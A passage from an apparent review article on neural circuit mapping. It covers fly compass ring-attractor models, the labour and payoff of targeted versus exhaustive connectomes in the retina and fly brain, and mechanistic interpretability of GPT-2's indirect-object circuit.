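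The circuit also changes its behaviour without any visible change in wiring. When the scene suddenly shifted, flies sometimes corrected vigorously and sometimes ignored the shift. Voltage changes in PFL2 and PFL3 neurons were more varied when flies were holding a steady course and corrected for the shift than when they were wandering and ignored it. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain adjusts the strength of the inputs to these neurons according to how firmly the fly is pursuing a goal. Inhibitory neurons that spread across the fan-shaped body could make this adjustment, but the team did not identify which ones do.

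### Connections without a known function

The map also contains prominent connections that no existing theory explains. The ellipsoid body has 18 EL neurons, a columnar type that spreads synapses across most of the ring, as compass neurons do. Several types of ring neuron, including ER6 and most ER3a types, provide strong input to EL neurons but make few or no synapses onto compass neurons in the ellipsoid body. When Hulse and colleagues published the map, nobody had recorded from EL neurons.

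The position of EL neurons suggests that they carry a second directional signal, perhaps one based on inputs that have little effect on the compass. But ring neurons linked to sleep also contact them, so EL neurons might instead connect the fly's orientation with its arousal. Recording from EL neurons while a fly turns, both when rested and when sleep-deprived, would help distinguish these possibilities.

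Many potential goal signals also remain untested. Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of cell types in the fan-shaped body whose anatomy would allow them to represent a goal as a sine wave. Activating FC2 with a laser can set a direction, but the fly may use other cell types for other goals, such as returning to food or following an odour. Mussells Pires and colleagues silenced compass and PFL3 neurons but not FC2, so their experiments do not show whether a fly can hold a course without FC2.

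## Models built on the wiring, and comparisons between insects

The hemibrain contains only 46 ordinary compass neurons, and several share each preferred heading, so the fly's ring effectively has 8 or 16 separate positions. Theorists had expected a ring attractor this small to be a poor compass. Modellers have since examined whether the reconstructed connections could support an accurate compass, and how wiring differences between insects affect the circuit's behaviour.

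### Why a small ring should hold few headings

Theorists picture the activity bump as a ball resting on a circular track, where each point on the track is a possible position of the bump. With a very large number of neurons, the track is level, so the ball can rest anywhere. With few neurons, the track has dips, and the ball rolls into the nearest one. The eight-neuron ring used above to explain ring attractors can therefore hold a bump centred on any neuron, but a bump midway between two neurons slips towards one of them after the slightest disturbance.

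*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) lists three errors that such dips should cause. The bump should drift to one of a few positions when the fly stands still, get stuck when the fly turns slowly, and move through some parts of the ring more quickly than others when the fly turns faster.

The team looked for these errors in ten flies walking on a ball in darkness, comparing the bump's position at the start and end of every pause longer than 0.3 seconds. The bump usually moved very little, and it did not collect at particular positions. In several flies it also followed slow turns, and its speed relative to the fly's turning was similar all around the ring.

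Seelig and Jayaraman reported that the bump often failed to move during small or slow turns in the dark. Noorman and colleagues also found that accuracy varied between flies, and they based their argument on the best performance they saw. They suspected that the experimental setup caused some errors, because the fly's head was fixed and the ball was heavier than the fly. Good tracking in a few flies is enough to show that a small ring need not have obvious dips, but it is weaker evidence about the typical fly. The calcium indicator also responds slowly, which could hide small irregularities in the bump's speed.

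### A continuous compass with four neurons

Noorman and colleagues then worked out mathematically how a small ring could avoid the dips. Their model uses the cosine connections of Kim and colleagues' "global" model, divided by the number of neurons, N:

W(d) = (−J₀ + J₁ cos d) / N

As before, J₀ sets the uniform inhibition and J₁ the part that varies with the angle d between two neurons' headings. For most values of J₁ the track has dips, but at N − 3 values it is exactly level. A ring of six neurons has three such values (12, 4 and 2.4), and a ring of four, the smallest that works in this model, has one (4).

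Suppose the four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with J₁ = 4 and J₀ = 2. Each neuron then excites itself with weight 0.5 and inhibits its two neighbours with weight −0.5 and the opposite neuron with weight −1.5. (In the fly, the self-excitation would correspond to the dense connections among compass neurons in the same wedge.) All four receive a background input of 5.

If the 0-degree neuron fires at a rate of 8 and the 90-degree neuron at 2, the first receives 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 8 and the second receives −0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 2, so neither rate changes. The other two neurons receive −8 and −2, so they stay silent. Any two rates that add up to 10 also stay constant. Rates of 10 and 0 represent a heading of 0 degrees, 8 and 2 represent about 14 degrees, and 5 and 5 represent 45 degrees. The ring can therefore hold every heading between 0 and 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the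 0-degree neuron falls silent and the 180-degree neuron can start firing, so the same pattern covers the rest of the circle.

This depends on the exact value of J₁. If J₁ falls from 4 to 3.6, the difference between the two active neurons shrinks by nearly two thirds every second, given the model's time constant of 0.1 seconds. Both end up firing at about 4.5, and the heading settles at 45 degrees. If J₁ rises to 4.4, the difference grows until only one neuron is active. In either case the ring can hold only four headings.

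### The cost of a small ring

Noorman and colleagues found that the acceptable error around a given value of J₁ grows in proportion to the number of neurons in the ring, as does the ring's resistance to random noise. Larger rings also have more values of J₁ that work.

In a ring with the wrong J₁, a turning signal v below a threshold v₀ cannot move the bump out of its dip. Above the threshold, the bump moves unevenly, and the ratio of its slowest to its fastest speed is approximately (v − v₀) / (v + v₀). When the signal is twice the threshold, the bump's fastest speed is about three times its slowest.

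Nobody knows whether the fly adjusts its synapses this precisely. The recorded bump drifted less than the model predicts, so the compass neurons may have internal properties that steady their activity. The cosine connections are an idealisation, and Kim and colleagues' laser experiments had given evidence against them, but Noorman and colleagues obtained similar results in simulations with other connection patterns. They therefore answered the objection that the fly has too few neurons for a ring attractor, but did not show how the fly's own circuit avoids the problem.

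### Three networks from one wiring diagram

In the preprint *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024) started from the hemibrain synapse counts for connections among the fly's compass neurons and Delta7 neurons. They grouped each population into eight units, then averaged the counts around the ring so that every unit had the same pattern of connections.

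The team converted the counts into connection strengths by multiplying them by unknown scale factors, one for each kind of connection: compass to compass, compass to Delta7, Delta7 to compass, and Delta7 to Delta7. The second and third factors affect the compass only through their product, which leaves three adjustable numbers. The team searched for values that would let the bump rest at any heading without outside input, with four of the eight compass units active, as in recordings.

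To hold the bump at any heading, the network must sustain two patterns of activity at once. One is symmetrical about the middle of the active group, and the other is lopsided. Adding more of the lopsided pattern moves the bump to one side. In the four-neuron ring, rates of 8 and 2 are the sum of a symmetrical pattern, 5 and 5, and a lopsided one, 3 and −3. If the fly's network could sustain only the symmetrical pattern, it could hold the bump at only eight headings.

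Biswas and colleagues found three kinds of network that met these conditions, with eight, six or four Delta7 units active at a time. When all eight are active, connections between Delta7 neurons must be extremely weak, with a scale factor about a hundredth of the one for connections between compass neurons. In the other two kinds, the two factors are similar in size.

The team compared the three networks against calcium recordings of compass neurons in four immobilised flies in darkness. All three fitted the recordings about equally well in every fly. The wiring and the compass activity together are therefore consistent with at least three explanations of how the Delta7 neurons support the bump.

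Biswas and colleagues also generated random sets of synapse counts with the same eightfold symmetry as the fly's, and found suitable scale factors for about 15 percent of them. So finding such factors for the fly's counts is only modest evidence that the fly uses this mechanism. When the team instead varied the fly's own counts by up to about 90 percent, it could almost always restore the ring attractor by adjusting the scale factors. The team suggests that neuromodulators might make such adjustments in a living fly, which would make the compass less sensitive to the exact number of synapses.

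### Recordings that could choose between them

The three networks predict different activity in the Delta7 neurons. A physiologist could record electrically from one of these neurons while the bump rests at several positions around the ring. In the network with all eight units active, the neuron should fire at every heading. With six active, it should be silent at about a quarter of headings, and with four active, at about half.

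Existing images do not show whether the least active Delta7 neurons are silent. Turner-Evans and colleagues found that Delta7 activity peaks opposite the compass bump, but the position of the peak does not show how low activity falls elsewhere. A calcium indicator may also miss weak firing, so electrical recordings would be more informative.

Recordings from pairs of Delta7 neurons would be a second test. If the synapses between them have a strong effect, the network with all eight units active is wrong.

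All three may also be wrong, because the model leaves out the ring neurons and the shifting neurons. Adding them would not necessarily narrow the choice, since each new cell type brings its own unknown scale factors. Biswas and colleagues expect to find more networks that fit the wiring as they add more types, each with its own predictions about activity.

### Fly and locust

Researchers can also find out what a feature of the wiring does by comparing species that differ in it. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the heading circuits of the fruit fly and the desert locust. Like earlier modellers, they inferred most connections from where neurons' branches overlapped in light microscopy images.

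| | Fruit fly | Desert locust |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ellipsoid body | Closed ring | Crescent with open ends |
| Glomeruli in the bridge | 18 | 16 |
| Delta7 inputs | Spread along the bridge | Confined to certain glomeruli |
| Offset of shifting neurons in the ellipsoid body | One tile | Half a tile |
| Simulated response to a sudden 120-degree change | Bump jumps | Bump slides |
| Simulated tolerance of variation in synaptic strength | Lower | Higher |

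The most obvious differences between the two circuits turned out to be the least important. The locust's ellipsoid body is open, but its compass neurons still form a functional ring because the neurons serving the two middle glomeruli of the bridge extend across the border between those glomeruli, joining the ends. Both circuits reduce to a ring of eight segments.

The difference in Delta7 neurons had a larger effect. In the fly model each Delta7 neuron inhibits all the others, while in the locust model it inhibits only the more distant ones. When Pisokas and colleagues suddenly changed the simulated heading, the fly model settled in about half the time the locust model took. They then gave the fly model the locust's pattern of inhibition. Its bump now moved gradually and took about as long as the locust model's, so the pattern of inhibition was the main cause of the difference in speed.

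To measure noise tolerance, the team randomly varied the synaptic strengths and counted how often the bump reached a new heading and stayed there for three seconds. The locust model succeeded more often than the hybrid, and the hybrid more often than the fly model. The team attributed the locust model's advantage over the hybrid to an additional feedback loop. Locust shifting neurons are offset by only half a tile, so they also excite the compass neurons that drive them. The noise comparison is less clean than the speed comparison because the team had optimised each model's synaptic strengths separately.

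Pisokas and colleagues relate the trade-off to behaviour. Fruit flies make very fast turns, while locusts migrate and need to hold a course for a long time. The explanation is plausible, but flies and locusts differ in many ways, as do mice and rabits in the starburst cell comparison. The study also did not test whether the bump moves more slowly in a living locust than in a fly.

In the fly simulation, the firing of Delta7 neurons varied by only about 10 percent around the ring, which looks doubtful because Turner-Evans and colleagues saw a peak opposite the compass bump. For locusts, the model predicts strong variation with heading, which earlier electrical recordings had found. The fly's inhibition may therefore be less uniform than in the model, and the difference between the species smaller.

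Both models also settled into a limited set of headings when the stimulus ended, as theorists expected of small rings. The team had tuned the models to produce a bump of the right width that stayed near two test headings, not to hold every heading. Later work by Noorman and colleagues suggests that this limitation may come as much from the chosen synaptic strengths as from the number of neurons.

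### Mechanisms that the wiring rules out

Reconstruction is more decisive when a model depends on a connection that does not exist. In the simulations by Pisokas and colleagues, P-EG neurons excited compass neurons directly, which made the bump much more tolerant of imbalances between the two sides of the brain. But Turner-Evans and colleagues found no such synapses in the part of the fly's ring they traced, and *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, which describes a later model of the circuit, calls these connections very weak. Direct P-EG feedback is therefore unlikely to stabilise the fly's compass.

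The same mechanism may operate in other insects. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports that in bees, P-EG and compass neurons connect directly in both directions in the ellipsoid body. A model of the bee compass based on the fly's wiring would omit this loop.

Distantly related animals may still share some features of the compass. In *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical framework for distinguishing theories of the compass. They applied it to flies and zebrafish and concluded that the two had independently evolved the same solution. Animals can share a general mechanism even if individual loops differ, as they do between flies and bees.

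Wiring is less decisive when the connections a model needs do exist. Both ring neurons and Delta7 neurons can inhibit the compass, and *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* cites a simulation in which the two together gave a more stable bump than either alone. The anatomy does not show how much each contributes in a living fly. Experiments on neural activity can narrow the possibilities, as Kim and colleagues' laser experiments did for the overall pattern of inhibition.

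Results from the fly's visual system suggest that wiring can sometimes predict much more. Turaga's *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* describes a model built from the connections of the fly's motion pathways, and its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 studies. This is strong evidence that wiring can constrain activity across a large circuit. The model could still be wrong about neurons nobody has recorded, since the three heading networks also agree about the compass neurons and differ only in the Delta7 neurons.

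## What targeted and exhaustive maps cost and what they returned

Neuroscientists have reconstructed the mouse retina and the fly's central complex both by tracing a few neurons to settle a question and by mapping nearly every neuron in a region. In the retina, the two projects shared researchers and images, which makes it easier to compare what each strategy required and what it produced.

### Thirty retinal neurons or 950

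Briggman and colleagues published their tracing of six ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells first. Two years later, the same three researchers and several collaborators reconstructed 950 neurons in a separate block of mouse retina. *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina* (Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues, 2013) presented the result as a resource for almost any question about retinal function.

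The team estimated that labelling the whole block by hand would cost about $10 million. Instead, students traced the cells' skeletons, while software divided the images into fragments. Joining the fragments along each skeleton restored the neuron's full shape, and the software could then measure the contacts between cells. It found 579,724 contacts among the 840 neurons in the final analysis. Briggman and colleagues had inspected 9,260 close approaches by eye. Doing the same for the dense map would have required about a million inspections.

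More than 224 students spent over 20,000 hours tracing cells for the dense map, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. They spent roughly 18 hours per cell, counting the 173 glial cells. For the smaller project, Briggman and colleagues thank 21 people for tracing. At 18 hours per cell, their 30 neurons would have taken about 540 hours. The real figure was probably higher, because starburst cells have long, thin branches, while about half the neurons in the dense map were small bipolar cells. Even several times 540 hours would have been a small fraction of 20,000.

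The dense map produced a wider range of results. It contained seven bipolar cells of a type that large genetic screens had missed. Helmstaedter and colleagues split one group of cells from a known bipolar type by their contacts with ganglion cells, and the group's even spacing across the retina supported the split. They proposed a circuit that could explain why one ganglion cell type responds more strongly to small dark spots than to small bright ones. They also predicted that another ganglion cell type is sensitive to motion, because starburst cells touch it extensively.

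In their earlier study of direction selectivity, Briggman and colleagues followed only contacts that looked like starburst synapses, so they could not have ruled out another large source among amacrine cells with medium or wide branches. The dense map filled that gap. Starburst cells accounted for about a fifth of the total contact area of the direction-selective ganglion cells, and no other amacrine type with medium or wide branches accounted for more than 2.5 percent.

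But the dense map could not have answered the 2011 question, because it included no recordings of the ganglion cells' preferred directions and every ganglion cell had dendrites that extended beyond the imaged block.

### Forty-four fly neurons or 25,000

Turner-Evans and colleagues traced 44 neurons of the fly's heading circuit in existing images of a whole brain. Hulse and colleagues worked from the hemibrain, which has about 25,000 neurons. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome*, software produced a first draft of the hemibrain quickly, but correcting it took two years and an estimated 50 person-years. About 3,000 of the neurons are in the central complex, which would account for around six person-years if proofreaders had spread their effort evenly.

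| | Retina, Briggman and colleagues | Retina, Helmstaedter and colleagues | Fly, Turner-Evans and colleagues | Fly, Hulse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue imaged | 6.3 million cubic micrometres | Over 1 million cubic micrometres | Whole brain | Part of the central brain |
| Neurons traced | 30 | 950 | 44 | About 25,000, including 3,000 in the central complex |
| Labour | 21 tracers | Over 20,000 hours | At least two people per neuron | About 50 person-years of proofreading |
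| Question | Does the wiring favour the null side, and by what rule? | No single question | Does the circuit contain the connections of a ring attractor? | No single question |
| Main results | Most starburst synapses come from branches pointing in the null direction | A new cell type, a catalogue of contacts and several proposed circuits | The main predicted connections exist, along with others no model had included | Most of the missing inputs, and candidate circuits for travelling direction and goals |

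The targeted studies produced far more answers to the original question per hour of work, but this comparison leaves out the questions that other researchers later answered with the exhaustive maps. The hemibrain website had more than 1,700 registered users when the Simons Foundation described it. Fifty person-years is about 100,000 hours, or some 60 hours per user. A physiologist could spend longer than that testing whether two cells connect. Asa Barth-Maron, a doctoral student who worked on the fly's sense of smell before and after the map appeared, called the older method taking "shots in the dark".

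The labour per neuron has also fallen. The hemibrain figure works out at about four hours each. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports that *FlyWire*, a later project, proofread an entire fly brain in 33 person-years. That is less than an hour for each of the brain's roughly 100,000 neurons. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 18 hours in the retina, because fly proofreaders corrected a software draft while the students traced from scratch. Still, tracing fewer cells saves much less labour than it did in 2013. Exhaustive mapping remains a large undertaking, and FlyWire took about five years and the help of hundreds of scientists.

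### What to image and what to trace

The strategies differ less clearly than the table suggests. In the retina, the targeted study traced far fewer neurons than the exhaustive one but imaged about six times as much tissue, because starburst and ganglion cells spread widely.

Deciding what to image is therefore separate from deciding what to trace. In the early 2010s, tracing capacity was scarcer than imaging capacity. Helmstaedter (2013), in *Cellular-resolution connectomics*, wrote that microscopes could already image circuits of hundreds to thousands of neurons, but data analysis was "massively lagging behind". A team could image broadly, trace only what it needed, and leave the rest for later.

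Other researchers returned to the block from the targeted study of 2011. Kim and colleagues used it to study bipolar inputs to Off starburst cells, and Greene and colleagues used it to study those to On starburst cells, though neither question had determined the block's size. For the dense map, Helmstaedter and colleagues also drew on images from the 2011 study. They measured 30 synaptic and 63 incidental contacts in its second, conventionally stained retina, and estimated from them that a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell with a total contact area of 0.08 square micrometres have a 50 percent chance of sharing at least one synapse. They then released their own images, skeletons and lists of contacts.

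In FlyWire, targeted work contributed to an exhaustive map. Mala Murthy, one of the project's leaders, told the Simons Foundation that most early users were neuroscientists proofreading the circuits they studied. In Murthy's laboratory, Christa Baker recorded from neurons that respond to courtship song, then spent about a month finding them in the draft map and tracing their connections. Full-time proofreaders worked on regions that nobody had chosen.

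Some choices must be made before imaging. Briggman and colleagues had to record from the ganglion cells while the retina was alive, and they recorded only responses to moving bars. Comparing wiring with responses to another stimulus would require a new retina. The choice of stain also limits later work. Kim and colleagues used a stain that made the cells easy to trace but hid the bipolar synapses, so they had to rely on contact area. An existing image volume therefore saves work on a new question only if the original team recorded and stained what the question requires.

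### The case for mapping everything

Morgan and Lichtman (2013), in *Why not connectomics?*, acknowledge that maps of synapses have limitations but argue that the maps will reveal essential features of circuits that are otherwise inaccessible. Jain and Lichtman raise the related problem of bias, writing that the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome is meant to include every connection, so it can contradict its makers' expectations.

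In an interview for Scientific American's *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind*, Lichtman said that science more often advances when data fail to fit existing ideas than when someone tests a great hypothesis. On this view, a map's main purpose is to suggest new questions, so it does not need one in advance.

The hemibrain map revealed two circuits that a team testing a hypothesis about smell would have had little reason to trace. The theorist Larry Abbott and his colleagues found a visual pathway that stayed separate from the rest of the fly's mushroom body, which neuroscientists had long regarded as a centre for learning about smells. Abbott called this "the biggest surprise". In the antennal lobe, an earlier stage of the smell pathway, researchers found a group of inhibitory neurons that mainly contact one another instead of the incoming sensory neurons.

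Targeted reconstruction can produce surprises too. Turner-Evans and colleagues found that compass neurons synapse back onto shifting neurons in the ring, a connection no model had included. But targeted reconstruction can reveal surprises only among the cells a team chose to trace, whereas an exhaustive map can also reveal partners nobody considered.

Exhaustive maps are also better at showing that a connection is absent. To claim that a neuron has no other major inputs, a researcher has to account for nearly all its synapses. Srinivas Turaga, who models the fly's visual system, told the Simons Foundation that ruling out a connection between two neurons is one of the most useful things a connectome can do for a modeller. Tracing every branch in a volume also helps catch errors, because attaching a branch to the wrong neuron leaves another neuron incomplete.

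### The case for starting from a question

Those who prefer to start from a question can cite the worm *C. elegans*. Its first connectome appeared in the mid-1980s, when biologists knew almost nothing about the physiology of its neurons. Even Viren Jain, who leads connectomics research at Google and advocates exhaustive maps, told the Simons Foundation that the worm map had a "complex legacy", whereas fly researchers "had questions they wanted to answer using that data".

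Jain and Lichtman acknowledge that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been "elusive". They also concede that a specific functional pathway is harder to extract from data that include every connection. They blame the complexity of evolved systems and argue that artificial intelligence can find patterns that people cannot. Researchers who start with a question avoid part of the problem because they decide beforehand which connections would matter.

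*Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* raises a more philosophical objection in response to *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary by Abbott and others on mapping an entire mouse brain. If the worm's connectome were as long as an airline seat is wide, the mouse's would stretch from Boston to Lisbon. *Promisomics* accepts the difference in scale but argues that the proposal treats the challenge as one of quantity and neglects the conceptual work. This objection to expecting a map to explain the mind would also apply to a targeted reconstruction if nobody had worked out what the circuit was supposed to do.

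A more practical reason to trace fewer cells is that a team with limited time could trace the same ones in several animals. A map of one brain cannot show which of its connections are typical. Researchers led by Mei Zhen reconstructed eight worms at different stages of development and found that about 40 percent of the synapses in adults, mainly between weakly connected neurons, did not appear in every animal. But Turner-Evans and colleagues traced one fly, and Briggman and colleagues had recordings from only one retina, so neither study made much use of repetition. Zhen's team showed that exhaustive maps can also be repeated if the animal is small enough.

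### When wiring fits more than one explanation

Both strategies face the objection that wiring alone does not determine what a circuit does. Jain and Lichtman cite Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder's *From the Connectome to Brain Function* (2013) on neuromodulators, which could let the same connections support different behaviour at different times.

Hanson and colleagues found a timing mechanism that nobody had inferred from the retinal wiring, and Biswas and colleagues fitted three different networks to one set of fly synapse counts. Tracing more neurons would not have removed either ambiguity.

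Advocates of maps mostly accept the objection and propose to add the missing information. Jain and Lichtman want to combine wiring with data on genes and proteins, using microscopes that can show molecular labels and synapses in the same tissue. They also suggest training models on recordings from some of the neurons in a mapped volume to estimate unknown synaptic strengths. For the fly, the Simons Foundation describes software that can already predict from a synapse's appearance whether it releases acetylcholine, GABA or glutamate.

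These additions narrow the possibilities, but more than one set of synaptic strengths may still fit the same recordings. Jain and Lichtman therefore propose a harder test of understanding, which is to predict the effects of silencing particular neurons or cutting particular connections. The objection also applies to targeted studies, but they have tended to include the relevant recordings from the start. Briggman and colleagues measured preferred directions before they traced anything, and Turner-Evans and colleagues silenced several of the cell types they reconstructed.

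### Were these circuits unusually easy?

The retina and the fly compass may make targeted reconstruction look more powerful than it usually is, because few circuits have so much prior research behind them. Physiologists had studied direction-selective ganglion cells since the 1960s, and theorists had worked on ring attractors since the 1990s. In 2013, Helmstaedter and colleagues called the retina one of the best-studied parts of the nervous system, yet they wrote that researchers had plausibly explained the underlying computation in only a few cases, such as direction selectivity.

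The geometry of both circuits also helped. A starburst branch responds best to motion in the direction it points, so an anatomist can infer its tuning from its orientation. In the central complex, a neuron's column indicates the heading it represents. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* notes that researchers can approximate many of this region's computations from the paths of its neurons, without seeing the synapses. Tracing the same number of neurons would reveal less in a tissue where neighbouring cells have unrelated functions.

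The retinal hypotheses also predicted clearly different synapse counts. Finding the ring attractor's connections in the fly supported that theory, but the test was less demanding because the theory had no equally developed rival.

One of these conditions was missing in the later work on starburst branches. Greene and colleagues divided the proposed mechanisms into four groups, according to whether they involved excitation or inhibition and whether they depended on the starburst cell's properties or its connections. Only the two groups based on connections required particular wiring patterns. The others depended on how a signal changes along the branch, which electron micrographs do not show.

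Three reconstructions addressed this problem but did not settle it. Two years after Kim and colleagues published theirs, Ding and colleagues still described the relative contributions of cell properties and network wiring as unclear, and their reconstruction supported only part of the proposed arrangement of bipolar inputs. Glutamate imaging, by Srivastava and colleagues among others, was needed to show how the responses of those inputs differ. The circuit was as regular as before and nearly as well studied, but the main uncertainty was about timing.

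The reconstruction of the zebrafish neurons that hold eye position was inconclusive in another way, because no competing theory had predicted different wiring. Published examples cannot show how often targeted reconstruction fails, since a team that traces its chosen cells and learns little has less reason to write a paper. The worm's wiring map went a long time without useful physiology to accompany it, which suggests that exhaustive maps have a similar problem, although a map that answers nothing at first can still be used later.

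### A coarse map with detailed samples

*A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, published in April 2026, takes an approach between targeted and exhaustive mapping. It covers the central complex in six insects: a locust, a cockroach, an earwig, a praying mantis, an army ant and a sweat bee. Imaging all six brains in full detail would have been too expensive for a small research group.

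The team therefore imaged each central complex at two resolutions. It imaged the whole structure with pixels of 40 to 50 nanometres, small enough to follow the main branches of every neuron, and selected parts with pixels of 8 to 12 nanometres, which showed synapses and fine branches. It placed the detailed samples along the paths of neurons belonging to the same repeating units, so that it could follow a unit's connections from one structure to the next.

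The team estimated that this made imaging 4.5 times faster on average and saved at least 362 days of microscope time across three of the species. It also reduced the amount of data by about the same factor. As a first test, the team reconstructed the heading neurons in all six insects. The neurons' types, numbers and paths were very similar across species, but some of their connections differed.

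The approach maps all the main branches but only some of the synapses. To fill in the rest, the team assumes that connections in the detailed samples recur in the other units. This assumption could be wrong. In the fly, Turner-Evans and colleagues made a similar one about the bridge, and Hulse and colleagues later found a different cell type in its outermost glomeruli. Coarse images might reveal a new cell type like this, but they would not show that a familiar type had changed its synaptic partners.

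eLife published the study as a preprint with an assessment by its reviewers, who called it important and found the time savings convincing. They judged the evidence for the segmentation method as a reusable tool incomplete, because the paper did not report error rates or the time people spent on annotation and proofreading. The factor of 4.5 therefore applies to microscope time, and the saving in human labour, the largest part of the work on the earlier maps, remains unmeasured. The reviewers also wrote that the evidence for the usefulness of maps without synapses "appears misleading", and they asked the team to release all of its software openly.

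Researchers could test the extrapolation on the hemibrain by hiding the synapses in most of its columns, predicting them from the remaining columns and the paths of the neurons, and counting the errors.

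## Single-behaviour and whole-model studies of artificial networks

Connectomics researchers put most of their effort into finding out which cells connect. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can read its connections from a file, but they still have to work out what the connections do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Some studies explain one behaviour in detail, while others try to describe everything a network represents.

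### Weights, activations and interventions

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A weight gives both the sign and the strength of a connection, which a synapse in an electron micrograph does not. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations, the values the units take for a particular input, correspond to neural activity. A researcher can record every activation for any input and repeat the run exactly.

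Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a running list of numbers, and the components in each layer read from it and add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. A head "attends" to the positions it gives the most weight. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position.

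A feature is a direction or unit in this activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output. A network circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour.

To test such a claim, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or its average over many inputs, while patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. Researchers can also change the signal along one connection without altering the component's other connections, which none of the silencing experiments in the fly could do.

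### A circuit for completing a sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences that call for an indirect object. One example begins with Mary and John going to a shop and stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

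The team chose the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it: find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether the model works this way and, if so, which heads carry out each step.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that influenced those, and so on towards the input. For each sentence, they made a control sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the signal from one head to a chosen target with its value from the control sentence. If the correct name's lead over the other name shrank, that path carried information the task needed.

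| Heads | Role in the proposed circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads, and induction heads together with previous token heads | Detect that a name has occurred before | They attend to an earlier occurrence of a token, or to the token after it, even in random sequences |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name mover heads away from the repeated name | Patching them makes the name mover heads attend more to the repeated name |
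| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name to the output | A name fed into them ranks among their top five outputs over 95 percent of the time, against under 20 percent for an average head |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the scores of the names they attend to | Patching them increases the right name's lead |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name mover heads are missing | They affect the output directly only after the team removes the name mover heads |

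The experiments also showed that the first group of heads mainly passes on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is, a detail the simple algorithm does not specify. When the team patched in outputs from sentences with altered positions, the right name's lead fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions made little difference.

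When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, performance unexpectedly fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. They suggested that the model had learned this redundancy from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. As with the overlapping loops in the fly's compass, a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

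### How complete the circuit is

The final circuit contained 26 of the 144 heads. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit included 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and position. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by setting everything outside it, except the MLPs, to its average on the control sentences. The circuit kept 87 percent of the right name's lead.

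A high score of this kind does not show that a circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the model's performance about as well. The team therefore added a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, performance should fall equally in both. It did when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, a gap nearly as large as the original lead. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

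The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from under 1 percent. An extra mention of the other name did not have this effect. The team admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

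Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the figure of 87 percent depends heavily on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They also got lower scores when they patched in values from individual control sentences instead of averages.

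The percentage also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the right name leads by 6 and 1 logits on two sentences in the full model, and by 4.8 and 1.5 in the circuit. Adding up the leads first gives 6.3 out of 7, or 90 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80 and 150, which average 115 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular sentence.

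Researchers still use the circuit as a reference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, because its discoverers worked out the role of each group of heads by hand. Automated methods have trouble recovering it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that each combination of search method and score finds a different incomplete part of the circuit.

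The circuit may also be specific to the sentences that Wang and colleagues used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In all three models, for some pairs of variants of the indirect-object task, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other.

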